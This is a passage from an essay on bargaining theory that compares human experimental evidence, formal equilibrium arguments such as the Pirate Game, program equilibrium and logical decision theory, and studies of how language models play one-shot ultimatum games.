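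*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of laboratory work, reports that several of these predictions fit the results well. When members vote on a proposal without amendments, they usually agree quickly. The most common winning coalition is the smallest one that can pass a proposal. Proposers get more than their coalition partners. In an experiment by Fréchette and Vespa, about 90 per cent of votes followed the equilibrium rule of accepting a share at least as large as one could expect from further bargaining.

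Proposers keep much less than the theory predicts. In the first experiments with this version of the game, they still did so after playing many times.

Kim (2022), in *One Bite at the Apple*, changed the rules so that a member whose proposal fails cannot propose again but can still vote, unlike a pirate whose proposal fails, who is out of the game altogether. In one version, three people divide 150 tokens, a proposal needs two votes to pass, and the sum shrinks by 20 per cent after each failure.

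In the third round, the only member who has not yet proposed can keep everything, because the other two have no further chances. The proposer in the second round can also keep everything, since the failed first proposer expects nothing from the third round and will vote for anything. (Kim assumes that indifferent members vote yes, the opposite of the pirates' rule.) In the first round, each of the two members who are not proposing therefore has an even chance of collecting 120 tokens in the second, which is worth 60 now. The first proposer buys one of their votes for 60 tokens and keeps 90, or 60 per cent. With seven members, the proposer has to buy three votes, but at a lower price each, and again keeps 60 per cent.

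Kim ran the games with students at the University of California, Irvine, each playing 15 times in changing groups. Under majority rule, groups accepted the first proposal 86.67 per cent of the time, and the most common proposals paid only a bare majority. In the last five games, proposers who built such a coalition kept about 51 per cent in groups of three and 31 per cent in groups of seven. The theory predicts 60 per cent for both sizes. An equal split within the coalition would give 50 and 25 per cent, so coalition members shared almost equally among themselves and gave the others next to nothing.

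The results of Kim's unanimity treatment make it hard to attribute the low share to a dislike of inequality. When all three votes are necessary, the first proposer is in the weakest position, because the other two may still get to propose. In equilibrium the proposer keeps only 20 per cent and gives the others 40 each. If fairness pulled proposers from the equilibrium towards an equal split, they should have kept between 20 and 33 per cent. They kept about 35, and only 5.44 per cent of proposals gave the proposer less than an equal share. Kim concludes that aversion to inequality is not what holds proposers back. His data seem to fit a cruder habit of starting from an equal split among the people whose votes you need and adding a little for yourself.

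Kim suspects that the fear of retaliation plays a part. Once a first proposal has failed, its proposer's vote is the cheapest to buy. Yet in groups of three, 29 of the 35 second-round proposals that paid a bare majority left the failed proposer out and bought the more expensive vote. As a check, Kim ran a version in which a random draw barred one member from proposing. The barred member's vote was just as cheap, but this member had given no one a reason to retaliate, and proposers left them out in only 56 of 126 cases. The gap is large, although it rests on few observations. Stewart's pirates want to see a proposer drown only when it costs them no gold, whereas some of Kim's students seem to have given up money to punish a failed proposer.

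Communication changes how people divide resources, although in theory talk before a proposal should make no difference because it is not binding. Agranov and Tergiman let five-member committees exchange messages under majority rule, and *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that proposers then kept significantly more, which brought the division closer to the equilibrium. Members competed for a place in the coalition by naming the lowest share they would accept, so the proposer no longer had to guess it. When proposals needed everyone's vote, members talked about fairness instead and the outcomes became more equal.

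### Long chains of reasoning

There seems to be no published experiment in which people play the Pirate Game. The nearest test of the same reasoning is *King of the Hill* (Dufwenberg and Van Essen, 2016), which mentions Stewart's pirates as a related problem. The players stand in a line. The first can stay idle, which ends the game, or charge an empty hill and become king. If the first player charges, the second can stay idle or depose the king, and so on down the line. The final king earns $8, a deposed king earns nothing, and anyone who never became king earns $4.

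With two players, the second would certainly charge, so the first should stay idle. With three, the first can charge safely, because the second would then face the same choice as the first player in the two-player game and should stay idle. With four, the first should again stay idle. Each player moves only once, so the game avoids the old puzzle of what to believe about an opponent who has already moved irrationally and will move again. The experimenters meant to give backward induction the best possible chance.

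The researchers asked each participant what they would do in every position, and counted the plans that matched the equilibrium in all of them. They also tried a "ring" version, in which all remaining players decide at once and the new king is drawn at random from those who charge. Some groups played the two-player game first, as practice.

| Players | Line | Line, after practice | Ring | Ring, after practice |
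|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 87% | | 79% | |
| Three | 24% | 59% | 4% | 42% |
| Four | 19% | 43% | 0% | 17% |

Some of these departures may have been reasonable caution. In the ring game with three players, charging first pays only if each of the others has at least a 77 per cent chance of playing correctly. Caution is harder to justify in the line game, where a 50 per cent chance is enough. At least 19 of the 21 people who played the three-person line without practice planned to leave the king alone in the second position. Charging first was therefore worth more than $7 on average, compared with $4 for staying idle, but at least 14 of the 21 stayed idle. Fairness doesn't explain this well, since a first player who charges takes nothing from the others.

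If people struggle this much when one player is added, few are likely to work out A's proposal in the Pirate Game, which takes three more steps of reasoning after the two-pirate case.

### Simple games, high stakes and long practice

Defenders of the theory reasonably complain that much of this evidence comes from beginners playing for small sums. In *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006) agree that people don't maximise money in every situation, but argue that they often learn to when they have enough time and adequate incentives. They also accuse behavioural economists of returning repeatedly to a few unusual games. Their main example of learning is the large literature on contributions to a public good, which help the group but cost the contributor money. Beginners contribute somewhat more than half of the time, but about 90 per cent of them stop as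 they gain experience.

They count the ultimatum game among the unusual games because every split is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. A group that starts with a custom of equal splits has little reason to leave it. In their computer simulation, proposers started with a custom of keeping $7 out of $40, and strategies that earned more became more common. Proposers' behaviour hardly changed for about 5,000 rounds, whereas a laboratory experiment typically allows about ten. This explains why practice has so little effect in the ultimatum game. But accepting this explanation means dropping the prediction that the proposer keeps nearly everything, which was much of what made the theory worth testing.

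Simplicity helps people play the equilibrium. Most people solved the two-player hill game without practice. But the ultimatum game is just as short, and people still don't play its equilibrium, so simplicity is not enough when the equilibrium offends one of the players.

Camerer's review found the usual ultimatum results for stakes of up to two months' wages. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues tested a wider range, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, in poor villages in north-east India. They worded the instructions to encourage low offers, because responders seldom get the chance to refuse one when a lot of money is at stake. Refusals almost disappeared at the highest stakes. Evidently, responders will accept an insultingly low share if the sum is large enough, much as they would in equilibrium.

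High stakes don't make a hard calculation easier, though. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder et al., 2022) examines more than 40 years of *The Price Is Right*, an American television show. Three contestants in turn spin a wheel once or twice, and the one whose total is closest to a dollar without going over wins. Backward induction gives the best rule for when to spin again. Contestants often broke that rule, although their choices improved over the decades.

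The case for practice is weakest in bargaining. In the hill game, a single round with two players more than doubled the share of correct plans in the three-player line. But Binmore and Swierzbinski concede that nearly all experiments on alternating offers with a fixed last round find little or no learning. Their own experiment had no fixed last round, and delay hurt one player more than the other. Subjects first played eight games against a computer that steered them towards a particular division, then 16 against each other. When the computer had taught a division that favoured one player and the equilibrium was an equal split, the group moved steadily towards the equilibrium. When the computer had taught equal splits and the equilibrium favoured one player, there was little or no movement. Binmore and Swierzbinski attribute this to a minority who are slow to abandon what they think is fair.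 Whatever the cause, practice brought people to the equilibrium when the equilibrium was also fair, which is not very strong evidence that they were learning to maximise.

Even experts who can calculate may choose not to play as the theory predicts. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) tested world-class chess players on two games. In the Race to 100, players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 can force a win, as can one who brings it to 80, 70 and so on down. Many of the chess players worked this out. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which lets the pot grow. Backward induction implies that the first player should end the game at once, but the chess players almost never did. Passing can earn more if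 you expect your opponent to pass as well, so the result probably reflects a lack of common knowledge of rationality, or players who were not purely selfish, rather than an inability to calculate.

The reply is also hard to test. Binmore and Swierzbinski's conditions are "sufficient" time and "adequate" incentives, and unless someone specifies beforehand how much is enough, a defender can blame any failure on too little of either. The most effective remedy in these experiments was the lesson in backward induction that Johnson and colleagues gave their subjects, rather than more time or money. They tested it most cleanly against a computer opponent, which subjects had no wish to treat fairly.

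### From people to language models

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) argues that a language model is an implicit computational model of humans because of how developers train it. Horton called such a model *homo silicus* and argued that economists could use it much as they use *homo economicus*, by giving it a budget, information and preferences and seeing what it does. He ran versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, through well-known experiments on sharing money, on whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, and on people's attachment to the status quo. The results were qualitatively similar to those from human subjects.

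Horton mainly wanted a cheap way to try out experiments before running them on people. Using his argument to predict how agents bargain requires the further assumption that a model which describes human choices well will also make those choices when it can win money for someone. This is plausible as a default, because a model trained on many accounts of people refusing insulting offers, and hardly any of people gratefully accepting $1 out of $10, should be more likely to produce a refusal.

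But human writing also includes economics textbooks and published results on the ultimatum game. A prompt that describes the game may lead a model to draw on those results, or on a lecture about subgame-perfect equilibrium, as easily as on accounts of people quarrelling over money. Horton discussed the worry that a model might just repeat the economics in its training text. If it does, its behaviour in a famous game is weak evidence of how it would negotiate a delivery contract, where nothing in the prompt points to that material.

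It is also unclear which people a model should resemble. The Machiguenga and the Lamalera whale hunters made very different offers, and neither group wrote much of the text on the internet. "Human-like" might mean typical of students at American universities, or it might mean a blend that matches no real population. A model that blended people who always offer half with people who offer almost nothing could match their average offer and still be wrong about every individual offer.

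Alignment training gives the argument some independent support. People who judge a model's answers may mark down a nine-to-one split as unfair, which could make the model more generous than the text it was first trained on. But judges also reward answers that follow instructions. If an owner asks for the best possible price, a helpful agent would negotiate hard, while a harmless agent might go easier on the other side. Judges may also approve of correct backward induction because it is correct. Alignment training could therefore push an agent towards the equilibrium or away from it, depending on what the developer rewarded and whom the agent takes itself to be helping.

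A more serious difficulty is that people miss the equilibrium for several reasons, and a model need not share all of them. Much of the gap in the three-round game closed once people learned how to solve it. A model that already knows backward induction, or can work it out before answering, may lack the limitation that caused most of the human departure. Horton's results also suggest that a single sentence in the prompt may override a human-like default. When he told his most capable model to care only about its own payoff, it chose accordingly.

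The human evidence is therefore a better guide to whether models will refuse insultingly low offers than to how they will play longer games, where mistakes in calculation explain much of what people do.

None of this applies directly to agents that learn a game only by playing it, because they are not trained on human writing or on human ratings of their behaviour. They meet Binmore's conditions far better than students do, because a program can play 5,000 rounds in the time it takes to read out the instructions of a laboratory experiment. Even so, the simulated proposers in Binmore and Swierzbinski settled at $30 out of $40, rather than nearly all of it.

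## The case that perfect rationality gives no single prediction

Both positions so far assume that the theory makes a definite prediction, and they disagree about whether machines or people will behave as it predicts. Another group of arguments is against that assumption. In many games, perfectly rational players could end up with any of several divisions, so the theory can fail to predict the result regardless of how real agents play. The Pirate Game is a hard test of this claim because it seems to have exactly one answer, in which A keeps 98 coins, C and E get one each, and B and D get nothing.

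### Votes that cannot change the result

Suppose A proposes to keep all 100 coins and all five pirates vote yes. A needs three votes and has five, so the proposal would still pass if any one pirate switched to no. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though B, C, D and E would all rather see the proposal fail.

The economist Steve Landsburg described an equilibrium of this kind for ten pirates in *Are You Smarter Than Google?*, a post on his blog, The Big Questions. He had set the puzzle to his classes for years and expected the textbook answer, until a student, Matt Wampler-Doty, persuaded him that there were many others. The textbook argument, which appeared on the blog a day earlier, relies on an unstated assumption that pirates always vote for the outcome they prefer. A rational pirate whose vote makes no difference doesn't have to do so.

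Subgame perfection ruled out the empty threats in the ultimatum game, but it doesn't narrow the prediction here. If the pirates vote simultaneously, "everyone votes yes" and "everyone votes no" are both stable after any proposal, because one dissenter can't change either result. Suppose every pirate would vote yes to one particular division, say 20 coins each, and no to every other. A then has to propose that division to stay alive, and no pirate can gain by departing from his strategy at any point. The same argument works for any division, so each of the about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 coins among five pirates is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

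The usual fix is to assume that each pirate votes as if his own vote decided the matter. When A asks for everything, B compares getting nothing now with the 99 coins he would get by proposing next, and votes no. The others also vote no, since they would either get a coin from B or get nothing and see A drown. A must again pay the textbook price for votes, so he proposes to keep 98 coins. Game theorists justify the assumption by pointing out that voting no never leaves B worse off than voting yes, and sometimes leaves him better off.

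One of Landsburg's readers made the same point by arguing that a pirate who can't prove that his vote is irrelevant should vote for what he wants. Landsburg agreed, but answered that in a Nash equilibrium each pirate knows the others' strategies, so he can prove it. The repair therefore works by adding a little doubt about how the others will vote. Suppose B thinks that C, D and E each have a 99 per cent chance of voting for A's greedy proposal. B's vote then decides the result about three times in 10,000. With 99 coins at stake, voting no is worth about three hundredths of a coin to him, while voting yes is worth nothing.

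This reply seems good, and a designer who dislikes relying on doubt can instead have the pirates vote aloud in turn, so that each knows whether his vote still matters. But this means adding either a fifth assumption or a particular voting procedure to "perfect rationality".

### Ties and large crews

The textbook split also depends on Stewart's rule that pirates vote to throw the proposer overboard when they would get the same gold either way. If they vote for the proposal instead, every proposer can keep all 100 coins. E expects nothing from D, so C no longer has to pay E. B and A can likewise get the votes they need without paying, because only the next pirate in line to propose objects.

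*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) reports the same effect in a different voting game, where one agenda setter repeatedly proposes how to divide a dollar. In one equilibrium, the agenda setter takes the entire dollar whenever there are at least three rounds. Voters approve proposals along the way because they expect to end up with nothing whether they approve or not. The paper also describes another equilibrium of this game, which it calls capricious.

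The rule about ties changes A's share by only two coins out of 100, so a defender could reasonably call the difference minor. It matters more when there are fewer coins. If the five pirates have only two coins to divide, A has to give both away under Stewart's rule but can keep both if indifferent pirates vote yes.

The crew can also outgrow the gold. Stewart reports a version by Omohundro, the author of the argument about AI drives, in which there are 500 pirates and still only 100 coins. Stewart numbers the pirates from the most junior, so the highest number proposes first. The familiar pattern lasts up to pirate 200, who needs 100 votes, buys 99 of them and keeps one coin. After that the solution changes:

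- Pirate 201 needs 101 votes. He buys 100 of them, keeps nothing and survives.
- Pirate 202 also needs 101 votes and must buy 100 of them. But 101 pirates would get nothing from pirate 201's proposal, including pirate 201 himself, and any 100 of them will do.
- Pirate 203 needs 102 votes. His own and the 100 he can buy leave him one short, so he drowns whatever he proposes.
- Pirate 204 also needs 102 votes. He has his own, the 100 he can buy, and that of pirate 203, who will die if he has to make a proposal himself.
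- Pirates 205, 206 and 207 all drown. Pirates 203 and 204 won't help them, because both are safe once pirate 204 is in charge.
- Pirate 208 needs 104 votes and gets them: his own, those of the three doomed pirates below him, and 100 that he buys.

From then on, a proposer survives only if his number is 200 plus a power of two. With 500 pirates, the crew throws the first 44 proposers overboard, and then pirate 456 survives by giving away all the gold.

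The theory doesn't settle which of the 101 candidates for a coin pirate 202 leaves out, so the other pirates can only guess. Stewart has pirate 204 buy votes from those who would certainly get nothing from pirate 202. But if pirate 202 chooses at random, each candidate has only a 100 in 101 chance of a coin, and one who judges a gamble by the average amount of gold it gives him should also sell his vote for a guaranteed coin. The list of pirates who might get a coin from pirate 204 therefore depends on how the pirates treat risk, which the rules don't mention.

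Whoever gets the coins, 44 pirates die and pirate 456 keeps nothing, but these results depend on the rule about ties. If equally rational pirates vote yes when indifferent, everyone except pirate 499 accepts a proposal from pirate 500 to keep all 100 coins. In a crew of five, the same change in the rule makes a difference of only two coins.

The best reply is to divide the coins into smaller units. If the pirates could split each coin into 100 cents, pirate 500 would buy 249 votes at one cent each and keep the other 9,751 cents. If indifferent pirates voted yes, he would keep all 10,000, so the two rules would again give almost the same answer. This argument therefore has little force for money. It is stronger when agents divide things that don't come in small units, such as seats on a committee or hours on a shared machine.

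### Voters who make mistakes

A little doubt rescued the textbook answer from the voting problem, but doubt also affects what A should propose. Let *e* be the probability that a pirate whose vote A has bought votes no by mistake. The textbook proposal passes only if C and E both vote correctly, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)². If death counts as zero gold, the proposal is worth this much to A on average:

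98(1 − *e*)²

A could also buy some insurance by paying D two coins, which is the price of D's vote. A then keeps 96 coins and needs any two of C, D and E to vote correctly. The probability that all three do is (1 − *e*)³, and the probability that exactly two do is 3*e*(1 − *e*)². Added together, these come to (1 − *e*)²(1 + 2*e*), so the insured proposal is worth:

96(1 − *e*)²(1 + 2*e*)

It beats the textbook proposal when *e* is greater than 1/96, or about 1.04 per cent, because 96(1 + 2*e*) is then greater than 98.

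| Error rate | Textbook proposal passes | A's average gold | Insured proposal passes | A's average gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 98.0 | 100% | 96.0 |
| 1% | 98.0% | 96.0 | 99.97% | 96.0 |
| 5% | 90.3% | 88.4 | 99.3% | 95.3 |
| 10% | 81.0% | 79.4 | 97.2% | 93.3 |

So the textbook proposal is better only if A is almost certain that his voters will vote correctly. GPT-3.5's agents often voted wrongly, so A could not have been nearly that certain of them.

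One of the calculation's three simplifications is that only the pirates A has paid make mistakes. Letting the others vote yes by accident raises the threshold by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, because this helps A only when someone else also makes a mistake.

Counting death as zero gold is a larger distortion, and it biases the result toward the textbook answer. Stewart's pirates put survival first. A proposer who does so should pay D at any error rate above zero, because a proposal that pays D is always more likely to pass. The prediction that A keeps 98 coins then holds only if mistakes are impossible.

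The calculation also leaves the prices of the other pirates' votes unchanged, which is hard to justify. If B would rely on D's vote alone, his proposal would fail with probability *e*, so D should prefer one certain coin from A to the chance of one from B. C proposes next if B fails, and could then keep 99 coins. At an error rate of 5 per cent, that chance is worth almost five coins to C, so he would no longer sell his vote for one. But B could also insure himself against errors, which would reduce C's chance of proposing and make C's vote cheaper again. A full solution has to work out all these prices together.

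A defender can fairly say that none of this counts against perfect rationality, which excludes mistakes by definition. A rational proposer who faces fallible voters should guard against their mistakes, and he can still use the theory to calculate his best move. But the size of A's share now depends on an error rate that someone has to measure by watching the agents play. They would also need to check the assumption that error rates are equal, since voters might be less likely to refuse five coins by mistake than one.

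### Moves that rational players never make

The textbook solution starts from the case where only D and E are left aboard. If all the pirates are rational, that case never arises, because A's first proposal passes. One of Landsburg's readers asked how the crew could have shrunk to three unless somebody had already acted irrationally, and what the remaining pirates should then think of one another. He suggested that a proposer who feared irrational voters enough might give away all 100 coins, 11 or 12 to each of the nine others.

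With five pirates, the problem could arise if A offers the textbook split and it fails because E, for no reason that the theory recognises, turns down his coin. B now offers D one coin. D should take it if C, proposing next, would buy E's vote for one coin and leave D with nothing. But E has just refused one coin. If he refuses again, C goes overboard and D gets all 100 coins. So if C would offer E only one coin, D does better to reject B's offer if he thinks the chance of a second refusal is above 1 per cent. B should have foreseen this, and so should C, who might now offer E more. The backward induction that determined what each pirate would accept assumed that nobody would learn anything from a move like E's.

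(When A brings about his own death by asking for too much, the puzzle is milder. The only pirate who has shown himself to be irrational is no longer aboard.)

Game theorists have fought over this mostly by way of the centipede game, the one in which two players take turns to stop or pass while the pot grows. A four-move version with the payoffs from Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, looks like this:

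| Where the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | $2 | $1 |
| Bob stops at the second | $1 | $4 |
| Ann stops at the third | $4 | $3 |
| Bob stops at the fourth | $3 | $6 |
| Nobody stops | $6 | $5 |

Bob would stop at the fourth move, so Ann would stop at the third, so Bob would stop at the second. Ann therefore stops at the first, and they get $3 between them instead of $11. But Bob gets to make the second move only if Ann has passed, and by this reasoning a rational Ann never passes. If she does, Bob may conclude that he was wrong about what kind of player she is. Passing is worth more to him than stopping if he thinks the chance that she will pass again is above one in three. If Ann can foresee that Bob might reason like this, passing could be rational for her, because it is worth more to her than stopping if she thinks the chance that Bob will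 pass is above one in three.

Robert Aumann's theorem in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* seems to rule this out. It assumes common knowledge that each player would choose rationally at every one of his moves, even those he knows play will never reach. Critics focused on this strong condition. In his 1998 note, Aumann called the paradox unsound and showed that the result for the centipede game doesn't depend on the assumption about unreached moves. Common knowledge at the start that everyone will choose rationally at the moves they actually reach is enough.

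The proof runs forwards. Suppose that, under this assumption, play could reach Ann's second move, the third in the game, but no later move. When Bob moves just before it, he knows that the game will end at Ann's move if he passes, so he would get $3 by passing and $4 by stopping. A rational Bob therefore stops, and play never reaches the third move. The same reasoning rules out every move except the first as the last that play could reach. Aumann notes that the weaker assumption is not enough in some games.

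Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, accepts that theorems of this kind are valid but denies that they settle anything. A player stays on the predicted path because of what he thinks would happen if he left it. Aumann insisted that his 1995 result doesn't cover what players would do after someone left the path, and Binmore answers that it then can't establish whether staying on the path is rational. He thinks a model of a player has to include irrational behaviour, because the other players would be foolish to ignore evidence of it. He also prefers a different equilibrium for the three-move centipede, in which Ann stops at once but Bob would pass one time in three if she passed. Ann is then indifferent between stopping and passing, so common knowledge of rationality no longer requires her to stop.

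Binmore lists Philip Reny, Cristina Bicchieri, Robert Stalnaker and several others who have tried to treat the problem formally. Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988) reported several paradoxes that follow from assuming common knowledge of rationality, and *Backward induction in games* (2000) describes critics who found the method's assumptions implausible or even incoherent.

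Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality at every move does not imply backward induction, which seems to contradict Aumann's proof that it does. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, built a model in which both results are true, and traced the difference to how Aumann and Stalnaker read the phrase "if the player were to reach this move". Roughly, they differ on whether a player who imagines reaching an unexpected move may also change his mind about the other players.

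According to *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994), to save the prediction, each player only has to know that the players will be rational at later moves, and needs no view about earlier ones. Bob can then treat Ann's pass as an accident and expect her to play perfectly from then on. This is consistent, and it may even be sensible when the other player has a shaky hand, but it seems less sensible when the other player is a computer program. A program that gets one move wrong because of a flaw in how it handles such offers will probably get a similar move wrong again, so its opponents have good reason to learn from the first mistake.

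The theorem is also limited in scope. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents it as a result about a natural class of games in which backward induction has a unique outcome. Ties can take a game out of that class, as when pirate 202 has 101 candidates for 100 coins and can leave out any one of them.

### Responders who commit to refusing

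In the arguments so far, the players choose each move when they come to it. An AI agent may instead run on a fixed program, and other agents may be able to read or predict it. If a proposer can predict the responder's policy, the responder benefits from a policy of refusing low offers, because the proposer will then avoid making them.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) worked out what happens when every player submits a program that can read the others' programs. He began with a prisoner's dilemma in which two programmers each decide whether to open private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own closed while the other opens theirs. In the ordinary game, rational players who care only about their own payoffs both keep it closed.

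Now suppose both programmers submit the same short program. It compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they match, and defects if they don't. Two copies of it therefore cooperate. A programmer who submits anything else makes the other program defect, and then gets at most the payoff from mutual defection. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play the game only once.

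Tennenholtz then proved a much more general result. Some set of programs makes an outcome an equilibrium whenever the players could bring that outcome about and it gives each player at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. Each program contains the agreed plan and instructions for punishing any player whose program has a different text. Similar theorems had long existed for repeated games, where players can punish a cheat in later rounds.

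In the ultimatum game, this result removes nearly all of the theory's predictive power. Each player can hold the other to zero, the responder by refusing every offer and the proposer by offering nothing. Every split of the $10 gives both players at least zero, so every split is the outcome of some program equilibrium. These include the splits that subgame perfection excluded, because the responder's threat to refuse is credible when the proposer can read the program that will carry it out.

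The matching trick is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one programmer writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, the two programs will defect against each other. That paper constructs programs that look for a proof that the other side will cooperate, so programs with different texts can still reach an agreement. Other programs simulate one another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) has an example with three pirates and 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects while the other two cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing, so ordinary rational pirates would not all cooperate. But any two of them can hire a lawyer, who ensures that everyone gets exactly 9. Since this threat can hold each pirate to 9 at most, programs that simulate one another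 can sustain the equal split.

These results show which outcomes are possible but don't help a player choose among them. Logical decision theory, a family of proposals associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, tries to guide that choice. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* contrasts it with causal decision theory, which says an agent should choose the act with the best physical consequences. Once the proposer has offered $1, the only consequence of refusing is losing that $1. A logical decision theorist instead asks which output of the agent's decision procedure would turn out best, given that other players may have predicted that output before they moved.

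Arbital illustrates the difference with a case from the philosophical literature. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies finds you dying in the desert and offers to take you to town if you will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing. If that would lead you not to pay, the driver can tell and leaves you in the desert.

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) applies this idea to dividing $10. When a responder of this kind meets a proposer who follows causal decision theory and can predict the responder perfectly, the responder refuses everything below $9. The proposer foresees this and offers $9, which reverses the usual equilibrium. When both players follow logical decision theory, neither has an obvious way to commit first. Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived a formal solution to this case, but he offers an informal one.

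Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair, and the proposer offers $4. Always accepting such offers would encourage them, but always refusing would leave both players with nothing whenever their ideas of fairness differed by even a cent. So the responder accepts at random, with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by offering less than $5. The proposer keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, so $6 times the probability of acceptance must be less than $5. *Probabilistic Negotiation* has the responder accept with slightly less than 5/6 probability, and Yudkowsky's formula gives 83 per cent. At 83 per cent, the proposer expects $4.98, compared with $5 for a fair offer, and the responder expects $3.32.

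The table sets this rule beside acceptance rates for people that Yudkowsky takes from an experimental paper.

| Offer | Rule: accepts | Proposer expects | People: accept | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more harshly than the rule prescribes. Yudkowsky suggests that this harshness may make sense if some responders accept almost anything, because a proposer who hopes to meet one of them needs a stronger deterrent. He argues that when people refuse offers, they look more like agents who understand each other's decision procedures than like people failing to reason. He may be right, but a dislike of being cheated fits the figures at least as well.

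The same logic protects proposers. If a robot refuses anything below $9, Yudkowsky would offer it $9 no more than 55 per cent of the time, at least if somebody designed it to refuse lower offers. The robot then gets no more than $4.95 on average, so nobody gains by building one.

A traditional game theorist can reply that these are all different games. If a responder can publish a binding policy before the proposer moves, publishing is the first move, and backward induction on the longer game correctly predicts a demand for $9. If the proposer can publish first, the prediction is an offer of $1. This defends the method, but it makes the predicted split depend on who can commit, in what order, and who can read whose program, none of which the four assumptions specify.

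Yudkowsky's rule is also incomplete, because it takes the fair split as given. According to Arbital, deriving one from first principles may be impossible. Two agents with different ideas of fairness will also sometimes fail to agree and get nothing. If they are dividing $10, a responder who considers $5 fair will reject an offer of $4 about one time in six. Yudkowsky accepts this loss, and cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can both avoid all such losses and give agents no reason to lie about what they want.

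Lying matters more outside the laboratory, where the sum to be divided is seldom common knowledge. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. If they agree that splitting the gain equally is fair, the price is $6,500. But if the buyer convinces the seller that the car is worth only $7,000 to him, the same rule gives a price of $6,000. The seller could prevent this by reading the buyer's program, but a sensible buyer would agree to that only if the seller's program were open too.

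## What language models offer and accept in one-shot division games

The three positions predict different results in a single ultimatum game. If rational-agent theory fits machines, a model should offer close to nothing and accept anything, and the percentages should not depend on the size of the sum or on who is playing. If models behave like the people whose writing they learned from, they should offer around 40 per cent, often refuse offers below 20 per cent, and give less when the other side cannot refuse. If perfect rationality allows many divisions, different models could settle on very different splits, but each model's offers should roughly match what the other side will accept.

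### Six models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models, mostly small ones, and ran all but GPT-5 mini on an ordinary notebook computer. As proposer, a model either played for itself or advised a person, and it faced either a person or another AI. Combining these roles and opponents with four stakes from $10 to $10,000 gave 16 cases. Araujo and Uhlig asked the models only how much to propose and why, without telling them to maximise anything or to be fair.

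To study responders, the researchers asked each model for the lowest share it would accept, or that its client should accept. The models never had to respond to an actual offer, so these minimums are only statements of what they would do.

| Model | Developer | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 23.2% | 11.8% |
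| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | DeepSeek | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Only GPT-5 mini came near the equilibrium in both roles. Mistral and the smaller Llama offered more on average than proposers did in any of the 15 small-scale societies that Henrich and colleagues studied, where the highest average offer was 58 per cent.

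The models' stated minimums fit poorly with the argument from human behaviour, whose best-supported prediction was that models would refuse insultingly low offers. For four of the six models, the average minimum was below 17 per cent, a share that people refuse about half the time. A model might still refuse a real offer above its stated minimum, but on these figures most of the models are closer to the equilibrium as responders than as proposers.

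### Stakes, opponents and clients

GPT-5 mini offered about the same percentage whatever the sum, as standard theory predicts. Four of the other models lowered the share they offered by 5 to 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the sum, while Gemma offered a larger share as the sum grew. The sums were only numbers in a prompt, and no money changed hands.

Who was playing often mattered more. The larger Llama gave away about 92 per cent of $10 when it played another AI for itself, but recommended offering about 20 per cent when it advised a person. These figures come from a regression that treats the two players' effects as separate. A more detailed regression puts the first figure at essentially the whole sum. The model's average offer of 44 per cent in the table resembles a human one, but it mostly combines very generous offers on its own behalf with small ones for its clients.

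DeepSeek's model, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Llama also offered less when they advised a person, but the drops were much smaller, at about 13, 10 and 5 percentage points. A supporter of rational-agent theory could reasonably argue that advice is the fairer test, since a client can use the money and a model playing for itself has no obvious use for it. But Mistral and Gemma offered about the same on average whether they were advising a person or playing for themselves.

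The more detailed regression shows that the effect of the stake can depend on the types of player. When DeepSeek's model played a person for itself, it offered half at every stake. When it advised a person facing an AI, it recommended offering a tenth at every stake. But when it played another AI for itself, its offer fell from 54 per cent of a $10 stake to 6 per cent of a $10,000 stake. The stake and the types of player together explain 94 per cent of the variation in its offers, and at least 84 per cent for Gemma and both Llamas. Tests of these models would therefore predict their offers well, whereas the equilibrium and the human average would not. Mistral's offers are much less predictable, with only 14 per cent of the variation explained.

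### How much money the proposers gave up

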